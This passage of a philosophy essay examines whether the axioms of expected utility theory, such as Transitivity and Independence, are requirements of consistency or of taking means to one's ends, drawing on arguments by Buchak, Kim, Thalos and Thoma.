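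A constructivist will object to this description of the woman. If preferences define utility, no fact prior to her preferences makes it true that she values every dollar equally, so we can't say that she and the other person want the same thing and weigh it differently. In the constructivist's view, Independence, like Transitivity, only relates one preference among lotteries to another.

This answers the charge as Thalos words it, because the theory can't prescribe a way of combining values that don't exist until the preferences do. But one can make the charge without mentioning values. To condemn the woman's preferences, the theory has to forbid her from letting a guarantee affect how she ranks gambles. The constructivist can defend this rule, perhaps by pointing out that only one ticket will win, but the rule limits how people may respond to risk as well as requiring their preferences to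 fit together.

A defender could also drop Independence and require only transitive preferences and some stable policy about risk. But a consistent person might then have no reason to maximize expected utility, which is the rule this reading was meant to explain.

### One demand or two?

Buchak points out that people sometimes describe decision theory as an account of taking the means to one's ends and sometimes as an account of consistency, and that it is far from obvious that these are the same.

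In simple cases, taking the means to my ends looks very different from having consistent preferences. If I know which action will get me what I most want, I only have to do it, and I could do that even if my other preferences were inconsistent. Under uncertainty, no action is sure to succeed, so we first have to decide which means count as good. According to expected utility theory, good means are those that lead to a person's ends *on average*, by her own estimates. Buchak treats this as a substantive claim, not a definition.

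She proposes that consistency in preferences has three parts. A person's preferences among outcomes must fit together. So must their preferences about which events to bet on, which show what they think is likely. And both must connect in the right way with their preferences among acts. Logical consistency has no such parts. The division also matches the mathematics, because theorists have proved theorems from weaker axioms. One set of axioms yields probabilities for a person but no utilities whose expectation they maximize. Another yields utilities without probabilities. A third, Buchak's own, yields both and combines them by a formula other than expected utility.

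Taking means to ends also depends on desires, beliefs and the connection between them. Buchak therefore suggests that consistency among preferences is an internal check on whether a person really prefers the means to her ends. Suppose a man cares only about staying dry, thinks it may rain, and believes that taking his umbrella will keep him drier if it rains and no less dry if it doesn't. If he still prefers to leave the umbrella behind, he breaks a rule that every expected utility maximizer obeys. We can describe his mistake equally well as inconsistency or as a failure to connect his preferences about means with his preferences about ends.

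Consistent preferences and good means don't always go together. Jones had consistent preferences but frustrated his desires by pouring away the whisky he wanted to drink. Jane, who couldn't compare £10 with a small chance of £15,000, wasn't consistent in the theory's sense, but she didn't choose bad means, because her desires don't determine which option is the better means. Sugden compares reason, as Hume understands it, to an algorithm that gives answers only for problems with the right structure. Whether a person's desires have that structure is a fact about her psychology, and she can't be irrational because they lack it.

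A defender of the consistency reading can accept both cases if she defines utility by preferences and replaces Completeness with coherent extendibility. But then consistency and taking good means are separate demands, and a person may meet one without the other.

Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, separates them further. He describes an experiment in which students compared two jobs. Job A paid $31,500 with 15 days of vacation, and Job B paid $36,500 with 5 days. Most preferred B when they had to choose. But when asked what salary would make a job with 5 days of vacation exactly as good as A, most gave a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred A. Kim takes such results to show that people often construct their preferences for the task in front of them instead of consulting a ranking they already have.

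Kim concludes that instrumental rationality requires people to be coherent only within each decision, relative to the goals at stake. Coherence across every possible decision would require them to evaluate complete descriptions of the world, down to the position of each particle, and nobody can grasp such descriptions. He compares this to asking people to rank dog alarms by how startling they sound to a dog, when the pitch is too high for humans to hear. It would be silly to insist that the ranking be transitive.

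This objection is strong against requiring a complete ranking of everything, but weaker against requiring that the preferences people already have not conflict. The students didn't need to consider every particle to see that they had ranked the same two jobs in opposite ways. A defender can say that they should settle on one answer, or that they changed their minds between the tasks. If they changed their minds, they were consistent at each moment, and it is less clear that they did anything wrong.

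People pursue most of their ends over a long time, but Thalos points out that expected utility theory lets someone change all her preferences overnight, as long as they fit together at every moment. Suppose a woman buys a violin on Monday, sells it on Tuesday to buy a cello, and sells that on Wednesday to buy a flute. She may satisfy the axioms each day, but if she keeps doing this she will never learn to play anything. Thalos argues that a theory of means and ends should judge a decision together with the others it belongs to, much as whether it is reasonable to skip brushing one's teeth one night depends on what one will do on other nights.

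Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a coin toss in which he could win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept 100 such bets. The 100 bets gain $5,000 on average, with only about one chance in 2,300 of losing money overall. Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximizer who would refuse one bet at every level of wealth he might reach must also refuse the series. Thalos objects that the proof assumes the colleague can stop partway, but the proof holds even if he can't. However much he has after 99 bets, one more would lower his expected utility, so 99 bets are better than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none.

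The proof is therefore sound, but it doesn't show which of his attitudes should change. A defender of expected utility will probably advise him to take the single bet too, since he is unlikely to feel the loss of $100. Thalos sees no reason for him to treat one bet like a hundred, and thinks this kind of consistency isn't worth having. Either way, the colleague's critics can't establish that he chose bad means just by showing that he broke an axiom.

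### Do people's ends require them to be consistent?

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that the main requirements of decision theory are not general requirements of instrumental rationality. The main requirements include transitive preferences, the version of Independence for choices under uncertainty, and the rule never to choose an option when one prefers another.

Thoma's argument depends on how we measure a person's success. Decision theorists usually judge choices by the person's preferences among whole outcomes, such as the academic's contracts. We could instead judge them by the person's more basic desires for features of those outcomes, such as rank and money. Thoma argues that defenders of the axioms switch between the two standards without anyone noticing, and that their case fails if they keep to either one.

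The academic paid the dean $60 over a series of trades and ended up with the contract she started with. Her preferences among whole outcomes are a poor measure of how badly she did. She prefers that contract without the loss to the same contract with it, but she also preferred the result of each trade to what she had before. The $60 looks like a waste because she has a more basic desire for money, and the trades frustrated it without serving any other desire.

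If basic desires are the standard, however, she can avoid the waste without giving up her cycle. She could refuse a trade even though she prefers the contract on offer, or change one of her preferences until the dean has gone home. On this standard, a preference matters only as a summary of what she desires, and it may be a bad summary. She may then have good reason to choose against it, though a defender of the axioms would say she shouldn't. Thoma gives the example of a viewer who plans to watch one episode of a television show and then, when it ends, prefers to watch another. If the new preference misrepresents what the viewer wants, choosing against it can be sensible. A person's desires may also permit several rankings of the same options, so moving between those rankings needn't conflict with her desires.

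Thoma reaches the same conclusion about risk. She argues that we can't justify even the least controversial principles of choice under uncertainty unless success depends only on outcomes, not on attitudes to the gambles themselves. But if success depends only on outcomes, the woman with the 100 tickets doesn't have to satisfy Independence. She can keep her dollar by holding on to the guaranteed $2,400, either against her preference at the time or after a temporary change of preference.

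The requirements do apply to people who want their choice dispositions to stay the same over time and across situations. Refusing a trade they prefer, or temporarily changing a preference, would frustrate that desire, so they have an instrumental reason to remove cycles from their preferences. Thoma grants that this is an unsatisfying answer to someone who asks why she should be consistent, because unless she already cares about a kind of consistency, obeying the axioms is one good way among others to serve her ends.

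Realists might try to derive Transitivity from desires, much as Jevons did, by supposing that every outcome has some amount of "desiredness" and that preferences follow it. Thoma answers that this argument assumes its conclusion. Someone who doubts that the academic can rank her contracts consistently also doubts that her desires for rank and money fit on a single scale.

Thoma's argument is much more damaging to Gauthier's view, which needs the axioms to follow from the efficient pursuit of ends, than to Savage's. Savage's defenders can grant her conclusion, because they never claimed that the axioms help people get what they want. But if they grant it, they can no longer give that as the reason consistency matters, though it is the most natural one, and they have to treat consistency as a requirement that binds us in its own right.

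They could also adopt Thoma's conditional requirement and reject step 3 of the objection. On this view, consistency binds only people who want to be steady, as Savage apparently did when he used his axioms to police his decisions. Cathy is content with her cycle, so the requirement doesn't apply to her and they could no longer criticize her. The view also still relies on a rule with independent authority. If people who want to be steady ought to obey the axioms, that is because people ought to take the means to their ends, whether or not they want to follow that rule.
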